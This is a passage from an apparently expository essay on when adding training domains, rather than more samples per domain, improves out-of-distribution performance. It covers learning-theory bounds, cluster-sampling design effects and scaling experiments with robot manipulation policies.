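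In *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, Kpotufe and Martinet (2018) measure this with the *transfer exponent*, γ. They compare how much probability the training and test distributions place within a distance r of a test input. The exponent is the smallest γ for which the training probability is always at least a constant times r^γ times the test probability. It is 0 when there is a fixed limit on how many times likelier any input is in testing than in training. It is infinite when some test inputs have no training data near them. The measure is asymmetric, so γ is 1 when the training inputs fill the square and the test inputs lie on the line across it, but infinite when the two are swapped.

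For any finite γ, OOD error still falls to the lowest achievable level, but more slowly. With N training samples, none of them from the test domain, the worst-case excess error shrinks in proportion to

N^(−(β+1)/(2 + d/α + γ/α)),

where d is now the dimension of the test inputs, α measures how smoothly the label probabilities vary, and β is larger when fewer inputs are close to a coin toss. Take α = β = 1 and d = 2. Halving the excess error then requires four times the data when γ is 0 and sixteen times when γ is 4. In the second case, a million training samples are worth only about a thousand labelled samples from the test domain, ignoring constants.

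No learner can improve on this rate across all such problems, even if it knows both input distributions exactly. A more sample-efficient learner can at best reduce the constant factor. *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) gives a similar result for estimating averages in the test domain, where extra smoothness cannot make up for a poor transfer exponent.

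*On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) defines an exponent t for a fixed hypothesis class, such that a rule's excess error in the new domain is at most a constant times its excess error in the training domain raised to the power 1/t. According to *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020), N training samples then count as about N^(1/t) samples from the new domain, so a million count as about a thousand when t is 2.

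This exponent can be favourable even when the two domains share no inputs. In one example, the training and test inputs lie on spheres of different sizes with the same centre, and every rule in the class splits space by a flat surface through that centre. The output of such a rule does not depend on distance from the centre, so its error is the same on both spheres and t is 1.

The exponent can even be below 1, which Hanneke and Kpotufe call *super-transfer*. Samples from the training domain are then more useful than samples from the new domain, the opposite of what the argument against larger n would lead us to expect. For example, if the task is to find the right cut-off on a scale and the training samples cluster around it, a learner needs fewer of them to locate it than it would need from the new domain. Clean laboratory data can likewise be more informative than noisy data from the field.

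All these favourable cases require the best rule in training to also be the best in the new domain. If it isn't, Hanneke and Kpotufe's bound has two parts, the excess OOD error of the best training rule and a term that shrinks as N grows. This is the weak form of the claim, since more data can't lower the bound below the first part.

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, express the same idea without an exponent. Their *weak modulus*, δ(ε), is the worst excess OOD error of any rule whose excess training error is at most ε. More training samples reduce ε. If δ(ε) goes to zero with ε, samples from the training domain are enough. Otherwise, its limit is the largest excess OOD error that could remain however many training samples the learner gets. For the original Coloured MNIST, the limit is 80 percentage points, because the colour rule has 90% error in the test domain and the best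 possible rule there has 10%. If the animal and background rules tie in training, whichever does worse in the test domain sets the limit, but a learner that happens to pick the better one can still succeed.

### Can anyone check the conditions before deployment?

If the owners of the camera system have unlabelled images from the place of use, they can easily count the night images and compare their share with the 1% in training. But ρ depends on every event, including those nobody has thought to count. The probability of a rare event is also hard to estimate from samples. If unlit roads make up 10% of images in use and appear in none of 10,000 training images, the ratio of their probability in the training domains to their probability in use could be zero or 0.001. If it is zero, no number of training samples is certain to be enough, but if it is 0.001, about a thousand times the usual number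 would be enough.

The sparse theorem is no easier to apply, because it depends on which features the true rule uses, and nobody knows that. In the census experiment, Aaronson and colleagues compared each column's distribution separately between the two states. The theorem concerns the joint distribution of the relevant columns, so they do not claim to have verified its condition. Kpotufe and Martinet say that γ is unknown in practice, and Hanneke and Kpotufe say their later measures are impractical to estimate.

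Two methods can be used without knowing the exponent. Kpotufe and Martinet's method finds inputs in the new domain with too few labelled training samples among their neighbours, and requests labels only for those. Hanneke and Kpotufe's 2020 method buys labelled samples from both domains in growing batches and stops when either set is good enough, at close to the lowest possible cost. Both need data from the new domain, so they can help a hospital that is about to install a tumour detector and can supply some of its own slides, but not a developer who has to decide, before any new hospital is known, whether the existing training data are enough.

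A developer needs labels from the new domain to check that labels keep their meaning there. Without them, the developer has to rely on outside knowledge, such as that the same pathologists follow the same grading rules everywhere. Arguments from such knowledge are strongest where the user controls the conditions, as in a factory that photographs every part under the same lamp.

The developer of the tumour detector has labels from all three hospitals, so they can at least train on two, test on the third and repeat this for each hospital in turn. This shows how well a rule transfers between the known hospitals. However, it provides only three comparisons, and collecting more patches from the same hospitals would not add a fourth.

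## How many domains are needed if each one supplies unlimited data?

The developer of the tumour detector could learn things from a fourth hospital that more patches from the first three would never reveal. How much a new hospital helps depends on how widely hospitals vary. Estimating an average is the simplest case to work out.

Suppose the developer wants to know how often a certain shade of stain accompanies tumour, averaged over the whole pool of hospitals, μ. The developer measures the rate in n patches from each of E hospitals and averages the E results. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true rate between hospitals, and σ² the variance of a single patch within its hospital. The estimate then has variance

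τ²/E + σ²/(En).

The first term comes from which hospitals happened to take part, and the second from which patches they happened to send. Collecting more patches per hospital shrinks only the second term.

If τ = 5 percentage points and σ² = 0.25, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome that occurs about half the time, then four hospitals with unlimited patches give a standard error of √(0.0025/4), or 2.5 points. Sixteen hospitals with 100 patches each give √(0.0025/16 + 0.25/1,600), or 1.8 points. The second estimate is more precise, even with only 1,600 patches, because it uses four times as many hospitals.

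### The design effect

Survey statisticians have long dealt with this problem under the name *cluster sampling*. Pollsters often pick a few towns and interview many people in each, because that costs less than travelling all over the country. People in the same town tend to resemble each other, so each extra interview there adds less information than an interview somewhere new. The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance, compared with the same number of independent draws from the whole population:

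design effect = 1 + (n − 1)r, where r = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The *intraclass correlation*, r, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. It is only about 0.01 in the stain example, but the formula multiplies it by n. The design effect is therefore about 2 with 100 patches per hospital, and about 1,000 with the tumour dataset's average of 100,800. For this purpose, the 302,436 training patches provide about as much information as 303 independent ones.

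Patches from one hospital, however many there are, are worth at most 1/r independent patches, which is 101 here. The first 100 are worth about 50 independent patches and the first 1,000 about 92, so all further patches from that hospital can add the equivalent of only about 9 more.

A developer can use the same formula to divide a fixed budget between recruiting hospitals and labelling patches. If recruiting a hospital costs as much as labelling 10,000 patches, the most precise estimate comes from labelling √(10,000 × σ²/τ²) = 1,000 patches from each hospital and recruiting as many hospitals as the budget then allows.

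Nobody knows τ in advance, and three hospitals give a poor estimate of it. If the rates at three hospitals have a standard deviation of 5 points, and rates across the pool are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for τ runs from about 2.6 to 31 points.

### How often does ERM follow colour?

Choosing a rule can be easier than estimating an average, because a rough estimate is enough when one rule is much better than the others. In a variant of Coloured MNIST, for example, shape is still 75% reliable in every domain, but the rate c at which colour matches the label is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each domain. Across the whole pool, colour therefore matches the label half the time and carries no information about it.

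With unlimited samples from E domains, ERM learns c̄, the average of c across those domains, exactly. On the pooled data, the shape rule has accuracy 75%, the colour rule has accuracy c̄, and the rule that predicts the opposite of what colour indicates has accuracy 1 − c̄. No combination of shape and colour does better than the best of these three. ERM therefore uses the colour rule when c̄ is above 3/4 and the opposite rule when c̄ is below 1/4.

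The probability that the average of the E values is more than 1/4 away from 1/2 is a volume. For E = 2, it is an area, because the pair of values is a uniformly random point in a square with sides of length 1. The points with an average above 3/4 form a triangle in one corner, with two sides of length 1/2 and an area of 1/8. The points with an average below 1/4 form a triangle of the same size in the opposite corner, so the probability is 1/4.

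The same reasoning works in more dimensions. Let each domain's shortfall be 1 − c. The average of E values exceeds 3/4 when the shortfalls add up to less than E/4. For E = 4 they must add up to less than 1, and that corner of the four-dimensional cube has volume 1/4!, or 1/24. For E = 8 they must add up to less than 2. The volume 2⁸/8! includes eight pieces outside the cube, each of volume 1/8!, in which one shortfall is more than 1. Removing them leaves 248/40,320, or about 0.6%. Doubling to include the opposite corner gives 1/12 for E = 4 and about 1.2% for E = 8.

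| Training domains, each with unlimited samples | Chance that ERM follows colour | Average error in new domains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 31.3% |
| 4 | 1/12 | 27.1% |
| 8 | 1.2% | 25.3% |

The last column follows because the shape rule has 25% error in every new domain and either colour rule has 50% on average. The column's figures are strict error floors, since n is already infinite. Each is an average over many possible sets of training domains, but a developer has only one set, for which the floor is either 25% or 50%.

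Suppose the learner chooses among the same three rules but has only one image from each of 64 domains. Each image's colour matches its label with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The learner picks a colour rule over shape only if colour does better by luck on the 64 images, which has a probability of about 0.2%. So the learner picks a colour rule less often with 64 images from 64 domains than with unlimited images from eight domains.

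Eight domains are enough here only because shape is 25 points better than colour across the pool. If shape were 55% reliable, ERM would follow colour whenever c̄ was more than 5 points away from 50%. The standard deviation of c̄ is about 29/√E points, so this would happen roughly 60% of the time with eight domains and still about 8% with 100. Each mistake would reduce accuracy less, though, since colour would be only 5 points worse than shape. In general, a learner loses the most accuracy on average when the gap between the rules is about as large as the random error in c̄, because it then often picks the worse rule and loses a noticeable amount each time. That gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√E.

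### A lower bound at n = ∞

Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, prove that this rate applies to every learner, not just to ERM. They assume that the learner knows each training domain's distribution completely, which is the case n = ∞. Let V be the VC dimension of the hypothesis class, and let E be at least V. Then, for any learner, there is some pool of domains on which its expected excess error is at least

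c · √((V − 1)/E),

where c is now a fixed constant. Excess error here means the average error over the pool, minus that of the best possible rule. If the labels lean clearly the same way across domains, the bound is lower and shrinks in proportion to 1/E.

In the hard cases, each domain has its own randomly drawn parameters. Unlimited samples determine these parameters exactly, but the parameters are only noisy evidence of which labels are best for the pool as a whole. Each domain therefore plays the role of a single sample in the classical theory. With V − 1 = 100 and a tolerated excess error of ε = 0.01, (V − 1)/ε² is 1,000,000. The classical calculation for a class with no perfect rule gives the same number, but it counts samples instead of domains. The constant is unspecified, so only the rate of growth is meaningful.

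Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, consider a pool in which every domain consists of one example, repeated forever. Every further sample from a domain is a copy of the first, so a learner with E domains has at most E distinct examples, however many samples it draws from each. The classical lower bounds then apply with E as the number of samples.

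Real hospitals are nothing like this. These are worst-case results, as are the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation, and they show only that some pools are this hard.

The upper bounds are more encouraging. Blanchard and colleagues gave the first, for kernel methods (a family of learners that compare inputs by a similarity measure). Gouk and colleagues, whose work began as a preprint by Li, Gouk and Hospedales, showed that under covariate shift the expected excess error of plain ERM is at most of order

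1/√(En) + 1/√E

for typical hypothesis classes. This has the same structure as the variance of an average, with one term that shrinks with the total number of samples and another that shrinks only with the number of domains. They also prove a lower bound of the same order for every learner, so no method can beat ERM by more than a constant factor across all such problems.

### Does accuracy rise with the number of domains in practice?

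Wang and colleagues tested their argument on the same variant of Coloured MNIST. They drew each training domain's colour agreement evenly between 0% and 100% and set it to 50% in the test domain. Colour doesn't help predict the label there, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. The table gives their results for ERM, averaged over five runs. The total number of images is calculated from their default of 7,000 per domain.

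| Training domains | Images in total | Accuracy in the test domain | Shortfall from 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28,000 | 67.0% | 8.0 points |
| 10 | 70,000 | 72.3% | 2.7 points |
| 48 | 336,000 | 73.9% | 1.1 points |
| 192 | 1,344,000 | 74.4% | 0.6 points |

The experiment used a fixed number of images per domain, n, so the total grew in proportion to the number of domains, E. Between 10 and 192 domains, the shortfall fell by a factor of about 4.3, close to the √19.2 that a 1/√E law predicts. But because n was fixed, a law based on the total number of images, 1/√(En), predicts the same factor. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more domains from that of more data.

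MNIST has only 70,000 digits, so beyond ten domains the same digits must recur in new colours, and the improvement from 72.3% to 74.4% can't have come from new handwriting. It could still have come partly from the labels. The recipe flips 25% of them at random in each domain, so a digit that appears in several domains will often have different labels. This makes the flips harder to memorise, so the network's shape rule could improve even if the network learned nothing from the colours.

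The calculation for unlimited data supports the same conclusion. It predicts an average accuracy of 72.9% with four domains and 74.7% with eight, whereas the networks reached 67.0% and 71.8%. The draw of colours may explain part of this difference, since there were only five runs. Limited data and imperfect training probably explain the rest. With four domains, the shortage of domains may therefore account for only about 2 of the 8 missing percentage points.

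In a further test, Wang and colleagues varied the number of images per domain (n) from 1,000 to 20,000. Accuracy still rose with the number of domains when n was 2,000 or more, but fluctuated a lot when n was 1,000. They ran each setting once and used the results to check the upward trend, not to compare many small domains with a few large ones with the same total number of images.

The paper also attributes the poor results of existing methods on the original Coloured MNIST to its having only two training domains. This explanation is plausible, but it goes beyond what the theorem supports. The theorem assumes that the number of training domains, E, is at least the VC dimension, V, and a neural network's VC dimension is far larger than two. The experimenters also chose the original test domain deliberately rather than drawing it at random from the same pool as the training domains.

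### Counting the hospitals where a rule fails

Dwork and colleagues judge a rule by the share of domains where its error exceeds a threshold. ERM can pick the wrong rule by this standard because it minimizes average error. In their example, one rule has 30% error in every domain, while another has no errors in half the domains and 50% error in the rest. ERM picks the second, whose average error is 25%, however many domains the training data covers. A hospital that needs error below 35% would want the first.

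Dwork and colleagues ask how many training domains a learner needs before its rule has error above the threshold t in only a small share of new domains. They assume that some rule in the class has error comfortably below t in every domain. Their learner, *min-max ERM*, picks the rule with the lowest worst-case error across the training domains.

In the variant of Coloured MNIST with random colour rates c, min-max ERM with unlimited samples follows colour only if every training domain has c above 3/4 or every one has c below 1/4. With E domains, the probability of this is 2/4^E, which is 1/2 for one domain, 1/8 for two, 1/128 for four and 0.003% for eight. With one domain, min-max ERM is no better than ordinary ERM because there are no other domains to compare.

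Suppose a rule fails, with error above t, in 10% of hospitals. It will pass at all three training hospitals with probability 0.9³, or 73%, even if each supplies unlimited patches. With 30 hospitals, the probability drops to 4%. If the class contained only one bad rule, this calculation would determine how many hospitals the learner needs. With many bad rules, one of them is more likely to pass at every training hospital by luck, so the number needed also depends on how varied the rules are.

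Dwork and colleagues measure this variety with the *domain shattering dimension*, d, which adapts the VC dimension by replacing inputs with domains and labels with passes and fails. For a chosen margin a, a rule passes in a domain if its error there is below t − a and fails if its error is above t. A set of domains is *shattered* if, for every way of dividing it in two, some rule in the class passes in every domain of one part and fails in every domain of the other. The dimension d is the size of the largest shattered set.

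For the random-colour problem with t = 35% and a = 5 points, d is 2. Suppose colour is right 90% of the time in one domain and 10% of the time in another. The shape rule passes in both, its opposite fails in both, and each colour rule passes in just one. These rules produce all four patterns of passing and failing, so the pair is shattered. No set of three domains can be shattered, because the error of any rule based on shape and colour changes linearly as c goes from 0 to 1, so a rule that fails at two values of c can't pass at a value in between.

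Their main theorem bounds the share of new domains where min-max ERM fails. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of training domains, the share is at most of order

(d log²E + log(1/δ))/E.

Ignoring logarithms and constants, keeping failures below 5% of hospitals with d = 10 takes on the order of 200 hospitals.

Min-max ERM requires estimating every rule's error in every training domain to within some ε. The best rule in the class must then beat the threshold everywhere by at least a + 2ε. More patches per hospital reduce ε, which allows a stricter threshold, but they don't reduce the bound on how many new hospitals fail to meet it.

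### Is the number of domains really necessary?

Dwork and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound for learners that know each training domain completely. The proof again uses a specially built pool of domains. Most draws give an easy domain, in which every rule in the class is perfect. The rest give one of d informative domains. Each informative domain has two possible versions, and a coin toss decides in advance which one is used. One version has flipped labels, diluted with easy cases.

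With t = 30% and a margin of 5 points, every rule has an error of at least 26.3% in at least one of the two versions of an informative domain. Yet for any outcome of the coin tosses, some rule in the class has an error below 25% in all the resulting domains. If the learner has never seen a particular informative domain, it can only guess which version is real, because even unlimited samples from other domains give no information about that domain's coin toss. To keep the share of failures below γ, the learner has to see about half of the informative domains, which takes on the order of d/γ draws because they are rare.

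The lower bound does not exactly match the upper bound. It concerns a slightly stricter threshold than the one that defines d, and it requires adding a few constructed domains to the original family. Without these additions, a learner needs far fewer domains for some families than one would expect from d. In one such family, no two domains share any inputs and the learner knows in advance which domains are possible, so it can choose a single rule that is best in all of them without seeing any training domain.

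A large pool of hospitals can still have a small d. Suppose the hospitals use five types of scanner, with one reference hospital for each type, and any rule's error at a hospital is within a/2 of its error at the reference hospital for the same scanner. Then d is at most five, even if there are thousands of hospitals. If every hospital is this close to a single reference hospital, d is at most one, and one training domain can be enough.

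Gouk and colleagues describe another such case. Suppose hospitals differ only in their mix of two patient groups, and the first group's share is always between 45% and 55%. Changing the mix then changes any rule's error by at most 10 percentage points. With enough patches from a single hospital, ERM's excess error across the pool is at most about 10 percentage points. Their 1/√E term also disappears if the hypothesis class contains the true labelling, every input can occur in every domain, and each input's probability varies between domains by no more than a fixed factor.

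Dwork and colleagues also prove that d is at most of order V log(1/a). Any class that is learnable in one domain from finitely many samples is therefore also learnable across domains from finitely many domains. This bound is not much help for neural networks, where V can be in the millions. d may be far smaller than the bound, but Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to compute, so a developer with data from three hospitals generally can't calculate how many more are needed.

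### When the new hospital is not from the same pool

All these guarantees assume that the new domain comes from the same pool as the training domains. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) drops that assumption and allows an adversary to choose both the training domains and the new one. Its motivating example is diagnostic tools built at leading research hospitals and used in remote clinics.

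No learner can guarantee low error in that setting, so the goal is to do about as well in the new domain as the worst rule that survives training. A rule survives if its error is no higher than some limit β in every training domain. The comparison is with the worst survivor because, without assumptions that link the new domain to the old ones, the data give no reason to prefer one surviving rule to another.

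Adding training domains helps only if they eliminate rules that the existing domains do not. In the original Coloured MNIST, with β = 26%, both the shape rule and the colour rule survive the two training domains. A hundred more domains in which colour is right between 80% and 90% of the time would eliminate neither, and the colour rule would still have 90% error in the test domain.

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu also consider a new hospital that can supply some labelled patches. In the worst case, these patches don't reduce the number of training samples the learner needs until there are roughly enough of them to learn from them alone. A small local sample may well help in easier problems.

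### How few samples per domain are enough?

If domains are so valuable, a developer might be tempted to collect one patch from each of thousands of hospitals. The b/n term in Zheng's bound, which extra domains do not shrink, implies a minimum for n. With the values Zheng uses for illustration and a tolerated excess error of 0.1, the condition is

n ≥ 921/E + 50.

This comes to 971 samples per domain with one domain, 142 with ten and 59 with a hundred, and it never drops below 50. This minimum is proportional to the VC dimension, which is very low in Zheng's illustration, so it would be far higher for a realistic model.

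This minimum comes from a single-author preprint and has the same weaknesses as the bound it rests on. An upper bound on error can't show that fewer samples would fail, and comparing the learner with a separate best rule for each domain treats it as if it had to learn each domain on its own. The same preprint contains a standard bound of order 1/√(En) on the gap between training error and expected error, which would allow n to fall towards 1 as E grows. Zheng sets this bound aside because it conflicts with the assumption that each domain needs enough samples. The 64 domains with one image each are a counterexample to any universal minimum above one, at least for average error.

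The minimum makes more sense when the learner has to judge each domain separately. One patch can't show whether a rule's error at a hospital is 20% or 40%. In Dwork and colleagues' 2025 analysis, min-max ERM uses on the order of (V + log(E/δ))/ε² samples from every training domain. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) likewise sets separate requirements for the number of domains and the number of samples in each. In both analyses, the number of samples per domain rises slightly as domains are added, instead of falling as in Zheng's formula, because the estimates must be accurate in all domains at once.

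*Rural Readiness* shows how much that last condition affects the number of samples needed. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the learner must match rules that pass in every training domain, the total number of samples has to grow in proportion to E × V in the worst case, or about V per domain. If rules that fail in a small share γ of the training domains also count as acceptable, the total drops to the order of V/γ, regardless of E.

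One of their learners achieves this by repeatedly picking a training domain at random and drawing a small batch of samples from it. For each rule, it records only whether the error on the batch is above a cut-off, and at the end it returns the rule with the fewest failed batches. Suppose the limit β is 15% and some rule has at most 5% error everywhere. The batch size is then a modest multiple of 0.15/(0.15 − 0.05)², or 15, and does not depend on V. A single batch is far too small to measure every rule's error at one hospital, but the learner combines the results of many batches. When new hospitals come from the same pool as the training hospitals, the learner still needs as many training hospitals as d requires, and its rule may fail at an extra share γ of new ones.

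## What happens when experiments vary samples and domains separately?

In the theorems, samples per domain (n) and the number of domains (E) are separate quantities, but experiments often confound them. Adding domains with n fixed also adds data, as in Wang and colleagues' test on Coloured MNIST. Keeping the total number of samples fixed avoids this but leaves fewer samples in each domain. If OOD error still falls, the new domains reduced it by more than the smaller n raised it. If it doesn't, the two effects may have cancelled out. The clearest design is a grid, with several values of n tested at each value of E.

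An experiment that varies the number of samples and the number of domains in a grid needs dozens of domains, and few researchers can recruit dozens of hospitals. Moving a robot's gripper to another room or generating another video game level is much easier, so much of the evidence comes from robots and games.

### Thirty-two rooms and a bottle

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, ran such a grid on robot arms that learn by imitation. A person performs a task many times with a hand-held gripper that carries a camera, and a neural network, called a policy, learns to predict the person's movements from the images. Each recorded performance, called a demonstration, is one sample. The team collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot.

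In one task, the robot picks up a bottle, tips it over a mug and sets it down on a coaster. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and places it on a mouse pad. For each task, the team visited 32 environments, used different objects in each, and recorded 120 demonstrations per environment, though only about 114 were usable for pouring. A domain is one environment with its objects, which they call an environment–object pair. They trained 21 policies, varying the number of pairs from 1 to 32 and the share of each pair's demonstrations from a thirty-second to all of them.

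They then tested every policy in eight new environments with new objects. Testers scored each trial without knowing which policy was running, and a score of 1 means every step went perfectly. The table gives the average pouring scores over 40 trials each, calculated from the raw scores in an appendix to *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. The blanks are combinations with too few demonstrations in total.

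| Pairs | 4 demonstrations per pair | 7 | 14 | 29 | 57 | 114 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | | | | 0.05 |
| 2 | | | | | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 4 | | | | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 8 | | | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 16 | | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Each row shows the effect of more demonstrations from the same pairs. With 16 pairs, going from 7 to 29 demonstrations per pair raises the score from 0.53 to 0.77, which contradicts the strong form of the claim. Going from 29 to 114 does not raise it further, as the weak form predicts. The same network reached 0.92 in the same rooms when trained on 32 pairs, so neither the robot nor the scoring limited the 16-pair policies to 0.77. Insufficient training is also an unlikely explanation, because the largest datasets got about nine times as many training steps as the smallest.

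Along each diagonal, the total number of demonstrations stays the same. With about 900 demonstrations, the score is 0.63 for 8 pairs, 0.77 for 16 and 0.84 for 32, so spreading them over more rooms clearly helped. With about 230, though, the score peaks at 0.69 with 8 pairs and drops to 0.58 with 32, when each pair supplies only seven. The mouse task has a similar drop at that total, from 0.82 with 16 pairs to 0.70 with 32. Either drop could be noise, given 40 trials per score, but it is plausible that a policy needs more than a handful of demonstrations per room when the total is this small.

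### How fast does the error fall with more rooms?

Lin and colleagues also fitted curves to the shortfall (1 minus the score), using all the demonstrations from each domain. They repeated the experiment with new objects in a single environment and with the same object in new environments. In each formula, E is the number of whatever varied.

| What varied | Shortfall in pouring | Shortfall in the mouse task |
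|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.825 × E^(−0.703) | 0.826 × E^(−0.697) |
| Environments | 1.180 × E^(−0.844) | 0.827 × E^(−0.466) |
| Both together | 1.068 × E^(−0.579) | 1.263 × E^(−0.683) |

These are power laws, in which every doubling of E removes the same fraction of the shortfall. When both vary, that fraction is about a third for the pouring task and 38% for the mouse task. The experiments showed no clear power law for the number of demonstrations from a fixed set of domains.

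The total amount of data grew with E in these fits, but this probably matters little, since in the grid the last doubling of demonstrations per pair adds almost nothing. Fitting each curve to six points is a bigger weakness. Three of the six curves predict a shortfall above 1 for a single domain, which is impossible. The formula also has no term for a minimum error, so it implies that enough rooms would remove all error. Lin and colleagues calculate that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs, and their formula for pouring gives about 3,200. They haven't tested either forecast.

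*Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) gives a reason to doubt such forecasts. It trained 76 policies on different numbers of objects and demonstrations for two tasks, disposing of rubbish and fetching drinks. Each policy received a box marking the object to handle and was tested in 480 trials with 16 new objects in a new environment. Performance kept improving with more training objects, but exponential and saturating curves fitted the results better than a power law. If that holds generally, the gains from adding objects shrink faster than the power laws suggest.

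Lin and colleagues also tested a wider range of demonstration counts, using 16 environments with four sets of objects in each. The pouring score rose from 0.48 with 64 demonstrations to 0.76 with 200, then was 0.78 with 800 and 0.73 with 6,400. This range is wide enough to rule out some kinds of slow improvement. If the shortfall from a perfect score at 800 demonstrations had shrunk in proportion to 1/√n, as estimation error often does, the score would have reached about 0.92 at 6,400.

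In the same data, a new object in a familiar environment helped less than a new object in a new environment. Four environments with four sets of objects each and 16 environments with one set each both give 16 combinations and about the same number of demonstrations. The four-environment setup scored 0.52 on pouring and 0.55 on the mouse task, while the 16-environment setup scored 0.74 and 0.70.

For policies trained on 8, 16 and 32 pairs, scores levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 total demonstrations, or about 50 per pair. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations each. Using this approach, four people collected the data for two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, in one afternoon. Average success in new environments was between 85% and 92.5% across all four tasks, but pouring succeeded in only 40% of trials in one of the eight environments.

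These new environments still shared the robot, the task and the category of object with the training ones, and one team chose all the rooms. The network's image-processing part had also been trained on a large collection of other images before it was trained on any demonstrations. Without that earlier training, the pouring score was 0.03 instead of 0.90, so the result does not show that 32 rooms are enough for a network trained from scratch.

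### From 3 homes to 104

Homes vary more than tabletops do, and household robots have to work in homes they have never seen. *π0.5*, by Black, Brown and colleagues, describes Physical Intelligence's model for controlling a two-armed wheeled robot. The model learned household chores from about 400 hours of data from around 100 homes, along with much more data from other robots and the web.

To measure the effect of the number of homes, the researchers first trained the model on other robots' data. They then continued training on data from the wheeled robots in 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations, adjusting the length of training so that every version saw the same number of distinct samples. Each of the 104 locations therefore supplied, on average, about 1/35 as much data as each location did when there were only 3. The researchers tested each version in mock kitchens and bedrooms outside the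 training set, where it had to put dishes in a sink, pack items into a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed.

Average performance generally rose with the number of locations, even though each location contributed fewer samples. The extra locations must therefore have more than made up for the lost samples. Because the total number of samples never changed, the experiment can't show whether more data from the first three homes would also have helped.

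This experiment included an unusual control, a model trained on data from the test homes themselves. Black and colleagues found that the 104-location model did about as well as this control. By that measure, the disadvantage of working in a new home had almost disappeared, and data from the test homes would not have fixed most of the remaining errors.

That result depended on the other training data. Two further models were trained without it, one only on data from the 104 locations and the other only on data from the test homes, and both did much worse. In the first phase of the full recipe, 97.6% of the training examples came from sources other than wheeled robots doing household tasks. The number of homes needed therefore depends on what else is in the training data. It also depends on the kind of novelty the robot faces, because in a separate test its success at picking up a named object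 improved faster for familiar object categories than for new ones.

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues followed this up in 2026 in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* by adding videos of people doing the tasks. In two cases, they filmed people in a home that the robot data did not cover. With the videos, success at tidying a spice rack in the new kitchen rose from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%.

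They then varied how much of the range of scenes and tasks in the robot data the model saw beforehand. The videos gave no benefit when the model had seen none or a quarter of that range, but helped a great deal when it had seen three quarters or all of it. So the variety of the old domains affected how much the model could learn from data about a new one. Leaving out scenes and tasks presumably also meant less data, so the difference can't be attributed to variety alone.

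### What counts as another domain?

"Number of domains" is ambiguous when domains differ in several ways, so a developer has to count them along the dimension that will change in use. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) varied the number of scenes and the number of objects separately. In one arm, a robot practised with a single object, a box, in 1 to 16 scenes. In the other, it practised with 1 to 8 objects in one scene each. Practising in more scenes raised success with the box in new scenes by 36.5 percentage points for one training method and 31 for another, but with new objects both methods fell below the untrained starting point. Success with new objects eventually rose as the robot practised with more objects.

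The line between a sample and a domain can also be unclear. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, trained a robot's vision on still images of many simulated environments, with several views of each state that changed the camera position, lighting or clutter. With 10 views per state, increasing the number of environments from 100 to 10,000 raised success under new camera positions from 27% to 43%. With 10,000 environments, increasing the number of views per state from 5 to 20 raised it from 38% to 48%.

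That is roughly 2.4 points for each doubling of environments and 5 for each doubling of views. The views were closer to new domains than to extra samples here, because the test was about new camera positions and each extra view could supply one. Counting the views as samples would make the result seem to favour larger n.

People can be domains too. *EgoVerse* (2026), a collection of first-person video for training robots, divides a fixed two hours of recording in one scene among different numbers of demonstrators and tests on someone new. With 16 demonstrators, each supplies 7.5 minutes. Further experiments divide eight hours among people across eight scenes, and four hours among varying numbers of people and scenes. Variety in people and variety in scenes both mattered, but their relative importance depended on the task.

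### When the total is fixed

Simulation lets researchers trade samples per domain for more domains on a much larger scale than is possible in real rooms. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) trained policies to stack cups in simulated worlds with different objects, layouts and backgrounds. It kept the total at 1,000 demonstrations while raising the number of worlds from 10 to 1,000, so the average per world fell from 100 demonstrations to one. Success in 100 new scenes rose consistently.

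The companion experiment kept the worlds fixed and added demonstrations. Success rose and then levelled off in both the training scenes and new ones. If out-of-distribution performance plateaus and ID error has stopped falling too, something other than a shortage of domains may be limiting the policy.

One such limit is specific to imitation. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) increased the data for folding clothes from 10 to 160 hours. The paper attributes the remaining failures to situations the robot gets into only through its own actions. An example might be a sleeve half-folded in a way no expert would leave it. More expert demonstrations can't supply these cases, even if they come from many different rooms.

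Not every fixed-total experiment shows a benefit from variety. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) reviews evidence on both sides. In RT-1, an earlier robot model, removing a quarter of the tasks left 97% of the data but hurt generalisation as much as cutting the dataset by up to 49%. By contrast, Long and colleagues (2026) trained on 200,000 video clips and saw no consistent gain from increasing the variety of scenes, objects or interactions alone. This result is ambiguous because more scenes meant fewer clips from each. Variety may have had no value in that setting, or the loss of samples per scene may have offset its value.

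### Games with almost unlimited frames

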